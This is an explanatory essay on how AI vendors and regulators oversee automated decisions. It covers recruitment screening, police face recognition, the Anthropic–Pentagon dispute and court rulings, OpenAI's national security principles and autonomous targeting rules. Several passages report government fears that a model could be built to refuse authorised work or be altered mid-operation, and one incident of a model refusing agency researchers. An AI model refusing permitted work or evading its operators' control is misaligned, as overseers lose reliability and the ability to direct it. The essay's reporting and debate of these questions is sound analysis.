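No vendor appears to have publicly suspended, restricted or warned a customer because nobody was reviewing its decisions. Vendors usually deal with customers privately, so unreported cases may exist. Belo's suspension became public because its chief executive complained, and none of the reporting on it concerns human review. Vendors do have the contractual power to act. Salesforce, for instance, treats any violation of its AI policy as a material breach, a serious failure that commonly allows a company to end a contract. But customers have little reason to spend money complying with a rule that no vendor is known to have enforced.

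Regulators have done more, so far mostly through recommendations and warnings. The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably using software to make decisions about job candidates, and all of them committed to act on its recommendations. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, intervened before a company had started using a tool to score and rank CVs. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports that the company had promised that a human would always make the final decision. The AEPD responded with a formal warning, which is not a penalty. It said the human must be able to assess the score critically and reach a conclusion that the score has not predetermined.

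The Dutch fine against Uber is unusually severe, and the case shows how hard it can be to establish the facts. Uber disputes part of the authority's findings and says it made no permanent deactivations without human review, according to TechRadar's *A computer should not make decisions on its own* (2026). The complaint dates from 2020 and concerns events as early as 2018, so Uber's appeal may depend on what its staff wrote down at the time. National Law Review's legal commentary *Automated Decision-Making* advises businesses to document any human review.

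European employers may soon need such records. On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement for 2027. National authorities that choose to join will examine how employers using candidate screening tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access to information. An employer that can't say how many of its low-scoring applicants anyone looked at will find it hard to show that it respected the first right.

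## When the customer is a government that wants fewer limits

A vendor that suspects an insurer of skipping review can ask questions, demand an audit and eventually cut the insurer off. These steps work much less well on a government. A police force or an army can use force, so someone can lose their liberty or their life because of a wrong match or a wrong target before any appeal. It can keep its use of a product secret, which makes most audits impossible. The government it serves can change the law that a contract refers to. The vendor's only strong tool is to refuse, and the government can punish refusal by cancelling contracts or by telling other companies to stop dealing with the vendor.

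### Police face recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Microsoft announced that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition and said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Congress passed none that year, and Amazon later made the suspension indefinite.

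Microsoft later wrote its refusal into its code of conduct. The code bans face recognition by or for US state and local police, so a contractor that ran searches for a city's detectives would also be in breach. The ban doesn't cover police forces abroad or federal agencies such as the FBI, but they would need Microsoft's approval before identifying anyone by face. For some other uses, Microsoft looks at the country's institutions. It lets a public body infer sensitive information about people without their consent if the use is lawful and the body answers to the courts in a country with a fair and independent judiciary. Microsoft may therefore have to decide which judiciaries qualify.

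Amazon's moratorium covers only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and they can still use it to look for missing people. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition service. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium and pointed out that the service has many features that don't compare faces. Outsiders could not tell from the disclosure which features the FBI meant to use.

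A vendor can enforce a ban more easily than a duty to review, because it only has to know who the customer is. But a ban prevents searches that a careful detective would have checked, and it binds only the vendor's customers. Kilmer ran his search in Florence four years after both companies had refused, and the system behind Robert Williams's arrest came from another vendor.

A city police department has little power to retaliate against Microsoft or Amazon. The federal government has far more.

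### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Claude when its dispute with Anthropic began. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute in detail. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

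The department's terms were looser than those for the public. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance, for different reasons. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible things that legislators did not foresee when they wrote the existing law. Better models might therefore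 remove the objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the department objected to letting a vendor make that decision. On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, also had a practical complaint. He said Anthropic had proposed in December that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, but a commander in the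 middle of an operation could hardly wait for an answer.

#### The designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the limits. That law allows the government to compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a product that is a danger to the supply chain would not also be a necessity.

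Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

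More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about dealing with it. The company feared that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

#### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the department was free to choose another vendor, but that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government had by then conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

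The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the department.

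The two courts could reach different results without disagreeing about Anthropic's motives. The appeals court read its statute as requiring no bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It found that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the ground that a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of risk the law describes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

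The courts also gave different weight to what appear to be the same incidents. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. Lin described an agency that had used the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

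The appeals court's reasoning puts any vendor that sets limits in a difficult position. A vendor that only writes its limits into the contract can't enforce them against a customer that works in secret, but if it trains the model to refuse, the government can call the model unreliable.

#### Where it stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed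 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile, the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in department work. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Contractors that have built Claude into their products face legal risk and disruption until Anthropic wins, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

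Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's public usage policy does ban both. But Lin says the company had offered the department terms with only two limits. Michael's complaint is more convincing when applied to a defence contractor that buys Claude on the public terms.

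### Who should decide

Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, Congress can hold hearings and change the law, and courts can enforce the Constitution. Voters can't remove Amodei, and a vendor that writes its own limits into defence contracts helps make policy for people who never chose it. Microsoft accepted part of this argument in 2018, when it wrote that elected governments should regulate companies and not the other way round.

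Soldiers also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". At the appeal hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

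Anthropic can reply that it declined to supply Claude for two uses but never tried to stop the government from doing anything. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department remove Claude if it wanted another vendor. A vendor may also know better than its customer where the product fails, and it can refuse to support a use without claiming authority over the customer's operations, just as an engineer can refuse to certify a bridge for tanks without claiming command of them. And "lawful" is a weak limit when an agency's own lawyers interpret the law in secret and no court has considered the new technique. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who urged a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

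The democratic objection to a vendor's refusal is serious if only one vendor can do the work, because its refusal may then decide what the army is able to do. If several can, the government can easily turn to another. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors to choose from. His statement undercuts his claim that the company was seizing a veto, but it also suggests that Anthropic's refusal did little to prevent the uses it feared.

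Either way, the democratic argument supports the government buying from another vendor, but not cutting a company off from customers that have nothing to do with the military. Anthropic could survive the attempt, and in November it went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. A small vendor that depended on defence contractors might have gone bankrupt before a court could help it, so it would have had good reason to accept whatever terms the department wanted.

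### OpenAI's national security principles

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published.

OpenAI's undated *Principles for National Security Partnerships* rules out support for mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment and accountability, and uses that evade the law or oversight. It leaves most other choices to accountable democratic governments and accepts that some of those choices will involve force.

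OpenAI describes human judgment more carefully here than in its general usage policy, saying it must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". Judgment can fail because reviewers defer to the system, don't have time to assess its outputs, or don't understand it well enough to intervene. OpenAI says it will consider whether a system allows real judgment "during the act of decision-making", not only whether a person is nominally in the loop.

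OpenAI does not support systems that make or automatically trigger decisions that directly affect an identifiable person's rights, liberty, safety, legal status or access to essential services. Under this rule, software could not determine by itself that a suspect meets the legal standard for arrest.

The rule on force is looser. OpenAI writes that "appropriate human judgment does not require a human decision on every discrete system action." People must instead make informed decisions about the conditions for using the system, including the type of target, the duration, the area and other constraints. OpenAI promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the targeting process but does not exclude them.

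These passages are consistent only if the commander's authorisation counts as the decision and everything the weapon does afterwards merely carries it out. On that reading, a person exercises judgment once, before anyone knows who will be in the area. OpenAI can reasonably defend this, because systems that intercept incoming missiles have to act too fast for anyone to approve each shot. But it has the strange result that police could not let OpenAI's model decide to arrest one named man, while an army might let it choose which vehicles to destroy, with unnamed people inside them.

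OpenAI's ban on mass domestic surveillance also has a gap. OpenAI defines such surveillance partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. An agency with legal authority and some constraints could argue that its programme falls outside the definition, as long as it didn't use the results for purposes OpenAI also prohibits, such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights. Anthropic was concerned about surveillance that existing law might allow.

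OpenAI expects its decisions on particular requests to build up "case law" that will clarify the principles. It promises to share these precedents within the company but doesn't promise to publish them, so outsiders may never learn how it has interpreted "appropriate".

### Directive 3000.09 and a targeting example

OpenAI's wording resembles the Pentagon's. The department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

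The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but many need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected don't need senior approval.

Suppose a commander wants to stop a column of tanks. She could authorise drones to attack tanks inside a marked area for two hours, without anyone approving each strike. Or she could use software that proposes 300 targets an hour and have an officer approve each one, which gives him 12 seconds per target.

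| Rule | Drones choose tanks within set limits | An officer approves 300 targets an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed if the weapon passes its tests and any senior review | Allowed without senior review, if the officer can exercise appropriate judgment |
| OpenAI's principles | Possibly allowed, after close scrutiny, if people can effectively manage the system | Probably not, because 12 seconds allows judgment in form only |
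| Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare | Probably not | Not clearly prohibited |

Anthropic's entry for the drones is only "probably" because Amodei has described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely. The department could argue that a commander who sets the area, time and type of target is still in the loop. Anthropic's public policy is simpler because it bans the use of Claude in targeting.

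Half an hour after the commander's order, refugees take shelter beside one of the tanks. The order was sensible when she gave it, and the law of war still protects the refugees, but the drones may not recognise them. Under the theory of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the attack meets the tracing condition because the commander can answer for it, but it fails the tracking condition because the drones don't respond to a fact that ought to stop them. Someone would have to watch the area and be able to recall the drones. The directive requires weapons to keep to the time and area the commander intended, but this doesn't protect people inside that area.

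The officer with 300 targets could in principle spot the refugees, but he probably won't in 12 seconds. So requiring human approval for each strike is not always safer than setting narrow limits in advance. OpenAI's test deals with the rushed officer better than either the directive or Anthropic's limit, as long as someone applies it strictly.

The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. A contract that permits whatever current policy permits would give the vendor no fixed limit, so a vendor that relies on the directive should copy the wording it wants into the contract.

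### Tailored terms for governments

Anthropic's public policy allows it to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor its use restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authority. It may do this only if it judges that the contract and the applicable safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms that the policy addresses.

One good reason for such a clause is that the public rules would bar an intelligence agency from tracking a foreign spy without his consent. But the clause sets no minimum restrictions. It doesn't guarantee that mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous warfare will stay off limits, even though Anthropic refused to give up those two limits in 2026. It is also unclear whether "use restrictions" include the requirement that a qualified person review high-risk decisions. If they do, Anthropic could let a benefits agency refuse claims without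 that review, as long as it considered the agency's other safeguards adequate.

A claimant who reads Anthropic's public policy would believe that a qualified person had to review her case, but the agency's contract might allow something else, and she would have no way to find out. Anthropic could solve much of this problem by publishing the limits it will never waive and the kinds of restriction it has relaxed for each type of government customer, without naming an agency or describing an operation. OpenAI's principles are more permissive about force than Anthropic's public rules, but OpenAI states that it will not support uses that conflict with its principles "regardless of the partner".

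### Oversight when the vendor cannot see the use

Anthropic had only the department's word that it would observe the two limits. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't see the department's prompts or directly observe how it uses Claude, and can't enforce the limits by technical means. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't access the scores. It also can't alter a model or shut it down after delivering it.

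A vendor in this position might hear of a breach from a journalist, an employee or a contractor. With an insurer, the vendor can sensibly start by asking it to explain its refusals, but a defence ministry may take a similar question as disloyalty. After an Anthropic executive commented to a contractor on Claude's role in an operation, Michael listed the comment among the reasons for treating the company as a threat.

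The remaining oversight has to come from inside the government. OpenAI writes that it should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use. For high-risk uses, it wants oversight by government officials who have the authority, expertise and access to do it. It also wants audit logs or software that detects misuse, if the risk warrants them. It offers to help courts, lawmakers and auditors learn how to oversee these uses. These are sound aims, but OpenAI doesn't say which official must see the logs, or what it will do if that official reports a breach.

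A more specific contract could name the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, as the overseer and require the department to log every target the software proposes, who approved it and how long that person took. The inspector general could then give the congressional defence committees a yearly count of approvals made in under 30 seconds, in secret if necessary. Someone outside the chain of command would see this information, even though the vendor would not. This protection depends on the inspector general's independence, and President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

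A vendor's refusal is also less effective after it has delivered a model. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. Anthropic could decline to supply the next model but could not take back the one the department already had. A vendor therefore has to settle the limits and who will oversee them before it hands over the model.
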